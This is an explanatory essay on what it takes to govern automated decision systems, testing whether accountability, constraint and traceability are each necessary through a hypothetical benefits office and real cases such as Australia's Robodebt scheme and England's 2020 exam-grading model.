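# Accountability, constraint and traceability as conditions for governing automated decision systems

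## Automated decision systems and the three conditions

An automated decision system is software, together with the people and procedures around it, that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people or organisations. Banks use such systems to approve loans, tax authorities to select returns for audit, employers to filter job applications, and welfare agencies to find overpayments. The software need not make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains a rule for federal departments, treats a decision as partially automated whenever a system gives the deciding officer a score, a summary or a recommendation.

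Some argue that a society can govern an automated decision system only if someone answers for it, something limits what it does, and someone can trace how it reached its decisions. These conditions are usually called accountability, constraint and traceability.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

The simplest systems apply a rule that a person wrote. For example, a program might refuse a grant to anyone under 18, and anyone who knows the rule and the applicant's date of birth can work out the result. The Canadian directive does not cover such a program if regulations set the age limit, because the program replaces nobody's judgement. Other definitions are wider. *What's in a Name*, a survey of definitions by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in the United States, warns that less complex systems can be just as harmful or inaccurate as more complex ones. A wrong date of birth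 on file can lead to a wrong refusal even when the rule is simple, so a wider definition is safer for anyone who has to judge a system.

A trained scoring model gets its rule from data. Developers give a learning program thousands of past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and the program finds the combination of features that best predicts the outcome. This produces a formula that gives each new case a score. Someone then chooses a cutoff, and the organisation acts on every case that reaches it. In Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll groups learned rules with written ones because the facts of the case determine the result in both. But a learned rule can be far harder to understand, and its errors harder to challenge.

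Many systems combine a learned score with written rules. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72. The threshold for review is 0.75, so the payment goes through. If it later proves fraudulent, an investigator has to ask both whether the model scored it badly and whether 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of payment.

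An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, describes a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that keeps information between interactions, plans several steps ahead, uses outside tools and can act without a person approving each step. Given a benefit claim, a scoring model returns a number, while an agent might look up the claimant's employer, ask for a missing payslip, compare the two and draft a refusal, then follow different steps for the next claimant. Agents have already begun to handle permits and benefits claims for governments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). They differ a good deal in independence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts agents that only carry out a predefined workflow,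 which may need little oversight, with agents that act independently and may need much more.

### The people and procedures around the software

A hypothetical benefits office screens 100,000 payment records a year. A model scores each record from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of overpayment. Every score of 0.75 or more triggers a repayment notice, for a total of 8,000 a year. The office employs five reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours a year.

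The model only produces the score. Someone at the office chose 0.75 as the cutoff, someone wrote the letter and set the deadline for objections, and managers decide how the reviewers spend their time. If the office lowered the cutoff to 0.70, more people could receive notices without any change to the model. A score of 0.75 means a three-in-four chance of overpayment only if someone has checked that about three quarters of the records with that score were overpaid. Even then, up to a quarter of the notices, or 2,000 a year, could go to people who owe nothing while the software works as its developers intended.

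For this reason, examining the software alone can miss the fault. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes a credit score that an examiner could study by itself, as part of a lending operation with its applicants and loan officers, or within the whole credit market. A score may rate risk accurately and still fail when loan officers use it, or shut a disadvantaged group out of credit.

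Lawmakers in the United States have moved in the same direction, as Winters, Cavello and Richardson show in *Lineage Entries*, a comparison of legal definitions. A federal bill of 2019 defined an automated decision system as a "computational process". The 2022 version, which did not pass, added a separate term for the whole decision process in which an organisation uses the system. Its drafters reasoned that automation can also speed up and enlarge an existing harmful process while hiding who decides. Cavello notes that the word "decision" in that bill may need revisiting now that AI agents act for their users.

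Human review is a person's examination of an automated result, before or after it takes effect. Under California's privacy regulations, finalised in September 2025, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that acts on the output without such a reviewer is deciding without human involvement, even if it has formally assigned someone to review it.

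Reviewers need time as much as authority. The five reviewers at the benefits office have 8,000 hours between them, or one hour for each notice if they do nothing else. If they tried to read all 100,000 records, they would have less than five minutes for each. Real offices cannot count on keeping even that many staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

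### Why older forms of oversight strain

Courts, legislatures and regulators developed their tools to oversee human decision-makers. A judge can ask an official what they were trying to do, but cannot ask software the same question. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) examines what would make automated systems "accountable and governable" given this mismatch, and its proposals are largely technical. The claim that governing these systems requires accountability, constraint and traceability is a broader response to the same problem.

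Kroll's Brookings essay explains that organisations have traditionally checked their decisions through audits, compliance work and review by senior staff, and that the speed, scale and complexity of software often make all of these checks ineffective. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule on holiday pay makes the mistake only in their own files, where a colleague may notice it. A model with the same flaw repeats the mistake in every similar record among the 100,000 and has little capacity to detect it. A manager who reads 100 of the year's notices sees 1.25% of them.

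Software also adds to the workload of the bodies that hear complaints. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases in which easily produced AI text increased demand for public services. For example, some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and attribute the rise largely to AI-generated claims.

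Kroll does not conclude that automation is beyond control. A computer can store the facts of a case, the rule and the result for later review, whereas an auditor can rarely establish what a banker was thinking. The organisation still has to build that storage, and agents make this harder because, as Solozobov argues, they spread a decision and its evidence over several components.

Discovering an error may also change little. The essay describes a points formula that Stanford's hospital system used to allocate its scarce COVID-19 vaccine doses. The formula gave much more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection, so senior staff came ahead of younger front-line doctors and nurses. Only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were in the first group. When the allocation team heard of this, it added two more residents and kept hundreds of senior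 staff who were working from home.

### What "governable" means

A system is governable when an outside authority can find out that it is going wrong, change or stop it, and have the harm repaired. The authority might be a regulator, a court or a parliament, but it must be separate from the organisation that runs the system. Suppose the benefits office's model gives seasonal workers scores that are too high. The system is governable if a regulator can discover the pattern, make the office correct the model or stop sending notices, and get the money back to people who paid without owing anything. At Stanford, the problem was discovered quickly, but very little of the harm was repaired.

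This definition does not specify how the authority gains these abilities. A regulator might learn of the fault from the office's files, from its own test cases or from many complaints. Whether any particular arrangement is necessary must therefore be settled by evidence and argument.

### The three conditions

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question and judge it, and the first party may face consequences. This definition follows Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which calls the party that receives the account the forum. A court, a regulator, a parliament, an employer or an affected person can be a forum. The first party must be obliged to give the account to a specific forum, so a press release does not qualify. The forum need not impose the consequences itself.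 Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but are often effective at getting people redress.

Under this definition, the benefits office and its managers can be accountable, but the model cannot. Kroll limits answerability to people and to organisations that can bear responsibility. The Brookings essay calls "the computer decided" a fallacy because humans determine what automation decides.

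Constraint is an effective limit on what the system may do. It includes the power to suspend the system or reverse its decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses current ways of governing AI, calls for both technical safeguards and institutional authority to compel changes. For example, the benefits office might have a policy of not collecting money while an objection is open. The policy is a constraint only if the payment software blocks the collection or staff reliably stop it.

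Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a decision was reached, as well as how the system was built, by whom and for what purpose. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that the system's development must be included, because a log of what a program did cannot explain why someone made it that way. Reconstructing an individual decision depends on the decision record, which stores the inputs, the software version, the rule or score, any human intervention and the outcome. For one repayment notice, the record might hold the income figures, the model version, a score of 0.81, the cutoff of 0.75 and the reviewer's name.

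Traceability is different from transparency, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Transparency means that outsiders can see that a system exists, how it works or what it decides. The benefits office could keep full decision records and show them only to an auditor, which would give traceability with little transparency. It could also publish its model but keep no record of individual cases, and then nobody could check whether a given notice came from that model. Kroll makes a similar point with a software lottery. Everyone understands the rule for picking a winner, but the operator can run the lottery millions of times in private and announce the draw it likes best.

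Explanation also differs from traceability, because it gives reasons in terms that a person can follow, such as "your employer reported more income than you did". Guidance from PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, lists traceability and explainability separately. A letter may offer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score, and the person who gets the notice may not understand even a complete record. A trace also does not justify a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) draws this distinction for software engineering. The record proves that the office applied a cutoff of 0.75, but whether that cutoff is fair has to be argued before a forum.

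The conditions are also separate from the means of meeting them. A governance model is an arrangement of laws, bodies and procedures for overseeing systems, such as licensing, audit or court review. An architecture is a system's technical design, including how its parts are divided and connected. Two countries could hold the same kind of benefits office accountable through different governance models, one through a court and the other through an ombudsman who reports to parliament. An office might replace its scoring model with an agent and find that its old decision records no longer capture how it reaches decisions, but it would still have the same need to trace them.

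### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one without which a result cannot occur, while a sufficient condition guarantees the result. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank and a flat battery will not start. Only a petrol car that ran on an empty tank would disprove the claim that petrol is necessary. An electric car would not disprove that claim, but it would disprove the broader claim that all cars need petrol.

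Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a program's source code is often unnecessary for demonstrating that a process is fair, because computer science offers other ways to do so. They argue that it is often insufficient as well, because even experts struggle to predict from the code what a program will do. With a trained model, the code shows how the model learns but not the rule it learned from the data.

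The claim is that an automated decision system cannot be governed unless it has accountability, constraint and traceability, but having all three does not guarantee control. The regulator may, for example, have too few staff to read the records. A single governable system without traceability would refute the claim that traceability is necessary, but not the claims about accountability and constraint.

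## Testing whether each condition is necessary

This section tests whether each condition is necessary by removing it from the benefits office, leaving the other two in place, and asking what a regulator could still do. If the regulator can still find out that the system is going wrong, change or stop it, and have the harm repaired, the office did not need that condition. If the regulator loses one of these abilities, there is a good argument that the condition is necessary, although a critic may find another way to restore that ability.

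A single system that was governed without one of the conditions would show that the condition is not necessary. A system that lacked a condition and went wrong is much weaker evidence that the condition is necessary. It can show how lacking that condition leads to failure, but the system may have lacked something else as well. Failures also tend to attract lawsuits and inquiries, while systems that someone quietly corrected rarely do, so the public evidence includes few real tests of necessity among its many examples of failure.

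### Accountability

Suppose the benefits office keeps full decision records and has software that can block any notice, but nobody there has to explain the notices to anyone. The records show that seasonal workers' scores are too high, but nobody has a duty to read the records, answer a claimant's letter or return money. The clearest loss is the ability to repair errors. It is also harder to find out what went wrong, because the records contain the cutoff of 0.75 but not the office's reasons for choosing it.

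In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) describes an employer in much this position. A data scientist designed its recruitment model, personnel staff chose the variables, an outside firm supplied the software, and a manager approved the result. Each can explain their own part, and an auditor can reconstruct the sequence, yet none of them can answer for the rejection. Heilbrunn also argues that accountability shrinks as organisations become better at tracing decisions. The recruitment example shows that a decision can be traceable without anyone being accountable for it, but the case is invented, and the paper offers no data on whether accountability is shrinking as traceability grows.

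*The Thing Itself Speaks* (Chopra and Singh, 2014), a paper on designing software that several organisations share, describes the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Investigators found no firm that had broken a rule, and pointed to a complex pattern of trading as the possible cause. Nobody was accountable for the combined effect of the firms' orders, although each firm was accountable to the exchange for its own.

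A hard spending cap can constrain an AI agent when nobody is accountable for it, but that does not make the agent governable. An agent that buys office supplies with a $500 prepaid card cannot spend $501, even if its owner has disappeared. But it could still spend $400 on a fraudulent invoice, and nobody would have to investigate or repay the loss.

A critic can improve the example by letting the regulator read the agent's logs directly and freeze the card at will, and by having a public fund compensate anyone the agent harms. The regulator can then discover the fault, stop the agent and get the victims paid, even though nobody who runs the agent has explained or justified anything.

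Replying that the regulator and the managers of the fund are themselves accountable to parliament weakens the original claim, because it then requires only that someone answer for the regulator, not for the system. A better reply is that the regulator in this example needs a lot: its own access to every system, enough staff to interpret the logs without help, and public money to pay for other people's mistakes. A regulator that has to get records, explanations or refunds from the organisation running the system depends on that organisation's duty to answer. Accountability is therefore necessary for most real systems, though not for every system one could imagine.

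### Constraint

Now suppose the managers must answer to the regulator and the records are complete, but nothing limits the software and nobody outside the office can suspend it or cancel a notice. The regulator can prove that seasonal workers are getting wrong notices, question the managers in public and publish a damning report, but the notices keep going out.

The argument that constraint is necessary is very strong, partly because it is nearly circular. The definitions of constraint and governing both include the power to stop a system, so the claim is close to saying that nobody can stop a system without the power to stop it. It is therefore hard to dispute but not very informative. In practice, the difficult part is establishing whether a particular limit holds.

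The most serious challenge comes from liability. A company that must pay damages for wrong decisions has a reason to avoid them, even if no law restricts its software in advance. Suppose a private debt collector uses the benefits office's model and sends 2,000 wrong notices a year. Each brings in $200 on average, or $400,000 in all. A victim who sues wins $300. If all 2,000 sue, the collector pays $600,000 and is better off correcting the model. If only one in ten sues, it pays $60,000 and still gains $340,000 from its mistakes. Liability can deter, but only if enough victims realise that they have been wronged and can afford to sue.

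Defenders of the claim may reply that liability is a form of constraint. That is fair when a court orders the collector to return the money, because the order reverses the decision. It is much less convincing when the only pressure is the fear of a lawsuit. If every pressure on an organisation counted as a constraint, the condition would exclude almost no organisation.

Constraint is still necessary under its original definition. Suppose the collector corrects its model because lawsuits have become expensive. This is a business decision, and the collector could reverse it next year if fewer victims sued. No outside authority can make it stop using the model. Liability may produce good behaviour, but without any power to halt the system or reverse its decisions, it does not make the system governable.

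### Traceability

In the remaining version of the office, the managers must answer to the regulator, and the regulator can halt the notices, but nobody can reconstruct how any notice was produced. Seasonal workers send in more and more complaints, but the regulator cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model, the cutoff or the income data, so it does not know what the office should correct before starting again. It also cannot identify which of the 8,000 notices are wrong.

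Chopra and Singh call traceability, the ability to trace actions to the people who performed them, an important mechanism that is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for accountability. A patient can hold a hospital to account for a leak of private information, whichever nurse leaked it. A customer can hold a network provider to account for a lost connection even if an outside attacker caused it. If Alice avoids detection by getting Bob to act for her, she is still accountable for what she did and may deserve a heavier penalty for bad faith.

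These examples refute the claim they address, but that claim is about accountability, and governability requires more. The hospital may owe the patient compensation without knowing who leaked the file, but it will struggle to prevent the next leak until someone finds out how the file got out. Even the duty to answer requires some information. Chopra and Singh write that accountability is "meaningless" if the party owed an account cannot observe the matter. In their example, a firm accountable to a stock exchange for testing its software must be able to produce the details of the tests. Similarly, the patient has to know that the information leaked and that it came from this hospital.

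Outcome tests present a different difficulty, because they can expose discrimination without any internal records. An investigator could send a bank 1,000 pairs of loan applications, with the two in each pair identical except that one comes from a man and the other from a woman. Suppose the bank approves 620 of the men and 540 of the women. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap, so the investigator would have good evidence that the bank treats women worse, and a regulator could order the bank to stop using its lending model.

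Repair is harder. If the same rates hold for real applicants, the bank refuses 460 of every 1,000 women and would have approved about 80 of them had they been men, but the test does not identify those 80. The regulator could, however, tell the bank to reconsider all 460 with a corrected model. The bank would need the women's names and applications to do this, but not an account of how the old model reached its results.

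A defender could count a list of names and applications as traceability, but that again weakens the claim. The bank needs to know only who applied, with what information, and what happened to them, which is far less than a full reconstruction of the decisions and the model's development. On this evidence, repair requires those basic records but not full traceability, at least where an authority can decide every case again.

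Full reconstruction matters more when errors differ from case to case. If the benefits office demanded repayment from one person because an employer mistyped a wage, a better model given the same wage would make the same mistake, so someone has to find the wrong entry. Outcome tests also need a system that accepts test cases. An investigator can invent a loan applicant, but would find it hard to invent a person with several years of tax records.

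### Related claims about control and responsibility

Philosophers have proposed other conditions that resemble these three. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account of meaningful human control, an idea that arose in debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate the account and apply it to automated vehicles and hiring software. It has two necessary conditions:

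- **Tracking:** the system, including the people who work with it, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and ignores the humidity.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system must be in a position to understand it properly, both technically and morally.

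Tracing is different from traceability. If the benefits office kept perfect records of a model that nobody understood, it would have traceability but not tracing. If a developer understood the model thoroughly but kept no records, the reverse would be true. Tracking also differs from constraint. A limit of 50 notices a day is a constraint without tracking, because it applies whether or not a notice is fair.

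Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a forum. A company owner who understands a system and directs it in every detail may have meaningful human control over it even if no court or regulator can intervene. Meaningful human control is therefore not sufficient for a system to be governable, and it does not seem strictly necessary either. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe hiring software that scores applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice without explaining the scores to the applicant or the employer. Even if nobody understood the scores, a regulator could compare the results for different groups and order the employer to stop using the software.

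The account is more useful for judging whether an organisation has assigned responsibility to the right people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A reviewer at the benefits office who has five minutes for each record and no power to cancel a notice lacks both, so a regulator should look beyond the reviewer to the managers who set up the work.

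The account is difficult to apply as a strict test because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. An overpayment model could respond perfectly to a manager's wish to recover money but not at all to a claimant's reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account, and *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition.

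Elden (2026) argues that responsibility requires discreteness (a separate decision to point to), authorship (someone whose decision it was) and publicness (some way for other people to know of the decision and judge it). These requirements overlap with the three conditions. A decision can be recorded only if it is distinct enough to identify, and an agent that adjusts a claimant's payments slightly every day may never make such a decision. A forum also cannot judge conduct that stays hidden from it.

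But responsibility and governability are different. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* separates responsibility practices (everyday praise and blame) from accountability frameworks (organised systems that use rules to reward or punish behaviour). An authority could stop a harmful system and repay its victims without settling who deserves the blame. So Elden could be right about responsibility, and a system without a clear author could still be governable.

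### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax data to look for welfare overpayments. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink, the welfare agency. This is known as income averaging.

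Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. But a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have because their work is often casual or part-time.

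About 648,000 people in the later class action had received automated notices, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021). According to the court's summary, the government used income averaging to unlawfully claim at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people.

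The scheme's records were detailed enough for the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) to reconstruct the case of Deanna Amato, who had worked in a café while claiming a student allowance in 2012. The department received her tax data on 21 August 2017 and then wrote to her three times at an address she had left in 2014. At 8.21 am on 27 February 2018, a compliance officer used averaging to calculate a provisional debt. Two phone calls went unanswered. At 11.42 am the next day, an officer decided to use the averaged figure. The department had instructed officers to treat such a figure as accurate enough if they could not reach the person and found no explanation on file.

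Carney (2019) recounts that Centrelink claimed A$2,754 from Amato and intercepted her tax refund of A$1,709.87. This case challenges the argument that automation leaves no identifiable decision, because the decision has a date and a time. It is less clear who authored the decision, because an officer made it, other people wrote the instructions, and still others had earlier chosen to use income averaging.

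Forums also existed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. The scheme continued despite this. People who received a letter often could not object because it did not explain why or how the debt had arisen.

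For about three years, Robodebt had records and forums but no effective limit on its method of averaging income. The case illustrates how a system can do harm without constraint, but it does not prove that constraint is necessary, because accountability was also poor. When someone won an appeal, the department could treat the ruling as applying only to that person and go on averaging everyone else's income.

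Amato's case challenged the method itself in the Federal Court. On 18 November 2019, the government conceded that it could not defend the case, and it abandoned the scheme the next morning (Carney, 2020). The court made its orders on 27 November with the agreement of both sides (Victoria Legal Aid, *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'*, 2019). The judge found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly through the year. The government also accepted that the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful (The Canberra Times, *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*).

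All three conditions were present when the Robodebt scheme ended. The government had to justify itself before a court, the parties could reconstruct the decision, and the court had the power to declare it unlawful. This is consistent with all three being necessary, but it doesn't show that any one of them was. The timing is better evidence that the court's power mattered. Records and tribunal rulings had existed for years without ending the scheme, but the government gave way within a day of conceding that it would lose in a court whose judgment it could not ignore. Public and legal pressure had also built up by then, so the court's power may not be the whole explanation.

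Repair took far longer. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. By the time of the class action settlement it had refunded A$707.9 million, and in June 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The government thus returned most of the money before anyone had established who was to blame, which supports the distinction between governing a system and assigning responsibility for it.

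The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The commission received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). It had to establish who created the scheme, how and why, and it reported in July 2023, more than three and a half years after the scheme had ended. Nobody had needed that history to stop the averaging or refund most of the money. This suggests that an authority can stop a system and return most of the money without knowing how it was built. It is not quite a counterexample to traceability, because the documents existed all along and someone could have reconstructed the history earlier.

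Further evidence led to more compensation. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the evidence led members of the class action to conclude that the 2021 settlement had been unfair, and they appealed. The government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it in June 2026, by which time the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

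### England's 2020 exam grades

England's exam-grading model lasted only days. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Schools and colleges sent in more than 5 million grades and rankings.

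The teachers graded generously. In 2019, 7.7% of grades at A level, the exams that English students take before university, had been A*, the highest grade. The teachers' grades would have raised this to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Ofqual worried that such results would not be credible and that students at cautious schools would lose out to students at optimistic ones.

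It therefore used a statistical model to standardise the grades. For each school and subject, the model predicted how many students would get each grade, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. The ranking then determined who got which grade. If the model predicted no A* at a school, the best student there could not get one, whatever the teacher thought. The model gave more weight to the teachers' grades where a school had few students in a subject, because no statistical method can reliably predict results for very small groups, so students in small classes were more likely to keep a generous grade.

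Returning the share of grades at B or above to its 2019 level would have meant moving about 14 in every 100 grades from B or above to below B. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. The other 3.6% differed by at least two grades. The 96.4% includes students who fell from A to B as well as those whose grades did not change, and a single grade can decide whether a student gets a university place.

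Ofqual had tested the model on data from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted the results of more than 90% of students to within one grade. The tests and the reassurance therefore used the same one-grade tolerance. Ofqual also looked for bias against particular groups and found no evidence of it. Even so, by 18 August, a few days after students had received their A-level results, the models used across the United Kingdom had been dropped and the statistics regulator had agreed to a review, as AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) reported. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), dated 20 August, gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

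Traceability was good in that Ofqual had published a description of the model and held the teacher's grade for every student, so it had a replacement ready as soon as it gave up the calculated grades. But the Royal Statistical Society, a professional body for statisticians, complained of a lack of transparency about how the regulators had developed their models. Ofqual clearly had the power to reverse the decisions, since it did so almost at once.

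Accountability is harder to find. Ofqual normally oversees the exam boards, but it had chosen this model itself, so it needed oversight from another body. The statistics regulator's review would come too late to affect that year's grades, as the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* acknowledged. The society says Ofqual was "forced to abandon" the model because of significant inconsistencies in the results.

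The Ofqual case is too unclear to show that public anger corrected the system without any forum, and that accountability was therefore unnecessary. Ministers had to answer to Parliament throughout, and the anger may have had its effect through them. If instead Ofqual simply changed its own mind under pressure, then no outside authority governed the system, and the case cannot refute a claim about what outside authorities need.

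The two corrections also differed in that only the students could see quickly that something had gone wrong. They received their grades at the same time, knew roughly what to expect and could compare results with their classmates. People received Robodebt notices separately, often about income from years before, and the letters did not explain the calculation. Both systems kept records from which an expert could have found the fault.

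Returning to the teachers' grades brought back differences in how generously schools graded, which were part of the reason Ofqual had standardised the grades. A student with a cautious teacher could lose a university place to an equally good student with an optimistic one. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* later reviewed the approaches of all four UK nations, which had used broadly similar methods. The regulator warned that public bodies might now be "less willing" to use statistical models, as Camden reports in *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*.

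## Finding out who must answer for a decision

An organisation can have managers, reviewers and a complaints office and still have nobody who must answer for a particular decision. An examiner can check whether anyone must in four steps: identify the decision and when it takes effect, list the people and organisations behind it, write down who owes an account to whom, and find out what the recipient can do with that account.

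### The decision and when it takes effect

At the benefits office, a model gives a record a score of 0.81, software compares the score with the cutoff of 0.75, a repayment letter goes out, the objection period ends, and the office starts collecting money. To identify the decision, the examiner should look for the first point at which the person will be worse off unless someone acts. Here that point is the letter, which demands money and starts the objection period. The score is part of how the office reached that decision, and the collection may be a second decision that needs its own check.

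*Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Daly, 2023) describes a 2018 Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision", because producing it did not involve "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". By that reasoning, someone with an official letter may have no decision to challenge. Daly adds that when a regulator merely opens a file on someone, courts do not yet require it to follow a fair procedure. Software that selects people for investigation can therefore go largely unreviewed by the courts.

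An omission can also be a decision. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing recommendation software that begins with one exact event, such as the absence of a particular film from one user's list of ten. A job applicant whom the software leaves off a shortlist is in a similar position and may never receive a letter. A person can be asked to explain why this applicant was missing from the shortlist of 3 March, and that question is much harder to evade than a general complaint that the software is unfair.

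### The people behind the decision

The examiner then lists who commissioned, built, configured, operated and reviewed the system. At the benefits office, the director commissioned it, a software supplier built the model, a policy manager chose the cutoff, the payments team runs the software and sends the letters, and the five reviewers check some of the results. Employers supply the income figures. The list can be longer for other systems. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, imagines a fatal self-driving vehicle crash in which software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user all played a part.

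The list should cover past as well as present staff. Bovens describes the conduct of organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Officials follow practices they did not start, and people often leave before their ideas turn out badly. If the manager who chose 0.75 left two years ago, the list should include both that person and whoever can change the cutoff now. The new manager may not know why the office chose 0.75, but can explain why the office still uses it.

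### Who owes an account to whom

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes an account to a forum. Chopra and Singh offer a practical way to write this down. Each entry runs in one direction, from an account-giver to an account-taker, and covers one expectation, often with a condition. In their example of a meeting, an invitee who has accepted is accountable to the organiser for attending.

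People are not accountable to others merely because others depend on them. In Chopra and Singh's example, the organiser may depend on a technician to repair the scheduling software, but has no grounds for complaint unless the technician has committed to doing it. Likewise, the supplier of a model may owe nothing to the person who receives a repayment notice, even though that person depends on the model.

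An entry also needs to state a standard, or the office could answer every question just by describing what it did. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, recommend deciding first what the account is for, because the purpose affects who should give it, to whom and by what standard. For example, a regulator that wants refunds for seasonal workers needs to know which notices were wrong. If it wants to punish someone, it also needs to know what the managers knew.

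A completed table for the benefits office might look like this:

| Who owes the account | To whom | About what | By what standard | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Person who receives a notice | Why it thinks the person owes money, and how much | Benefits law and the person's actual income | Objection, then appeal to a tribunal |
| Benefits office | Tribunal | Whether this person owes this debt | Benefits law | Cancellation of the notice |
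| Benefits office | Regulator | Errors across all notices, including those to seasonal workers | Legal duties of accuracy and equal treatment | Order to correct the model, stop the notices or refund money |
| Minister | Parliament | The use of the system and its cost | The law and the minister's statements to parliament | Criticism, new legislation or resignation |
| Software supplier | Benefits office | How it built, tested and changed the model | Accuracy promised in the contract | Withheld payment or loss of the contract |
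| Policy manager | Director of the office | The choice of 0.75 as the cutoff | The office's limit on wrong notices | New cutoff or disciplinary action |
| Reviewer | Head of the review team | How they checked the records they received | The review procedure, given the time allowed | Retraining or disciplinary action |

In the first row, the condition is that the office sends someone a notice. The office must then explain to that person why it thinks they owe the money. This makes the recipient a forum, but a weak one, because only the tribunal can cancel the notice.

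Chopra and Singh apply their method to a study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. The original study treated the patient as an object passed between departments, while Chopra and Singh treat the patient as a party to whom the hospital owes adequate care. They also add entries for duties between departments of equal rank, such as the emergency department's duty to give the receiving ward a complete report on the patient. An examiner who follows only the chain of command would miss these duties. At the benefits office, the payments team might owe the reviewers a warning before it changes the letter. Chopra and Singh acknowledge that nobody can force the parties to meet these expectations, but a written entry gives the hospital formal grounds for calling them to account.

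### Whether the forum has any power

Bovens divides account-giving into three stages. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. The examiner should check that each forum in the table can get the information it needs, including information the office would prefer to withhold, and that its judgement can have consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, so a regulator that has never issued a fine can still be a forum. To test this, the examiner can ask when the forum last demanded documents, how long they took to arrive and what changed afterwards.

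Some forums rely on others for their power. An ombudsman may expose mismanagement to parliament, which puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. The examiner has to check each of these steps, because the ombudsman's report may achieve nothing if parliament ignores it. Bovens is more doubtful about interest groups and public panels, which often cannot judge or sanction anyone.

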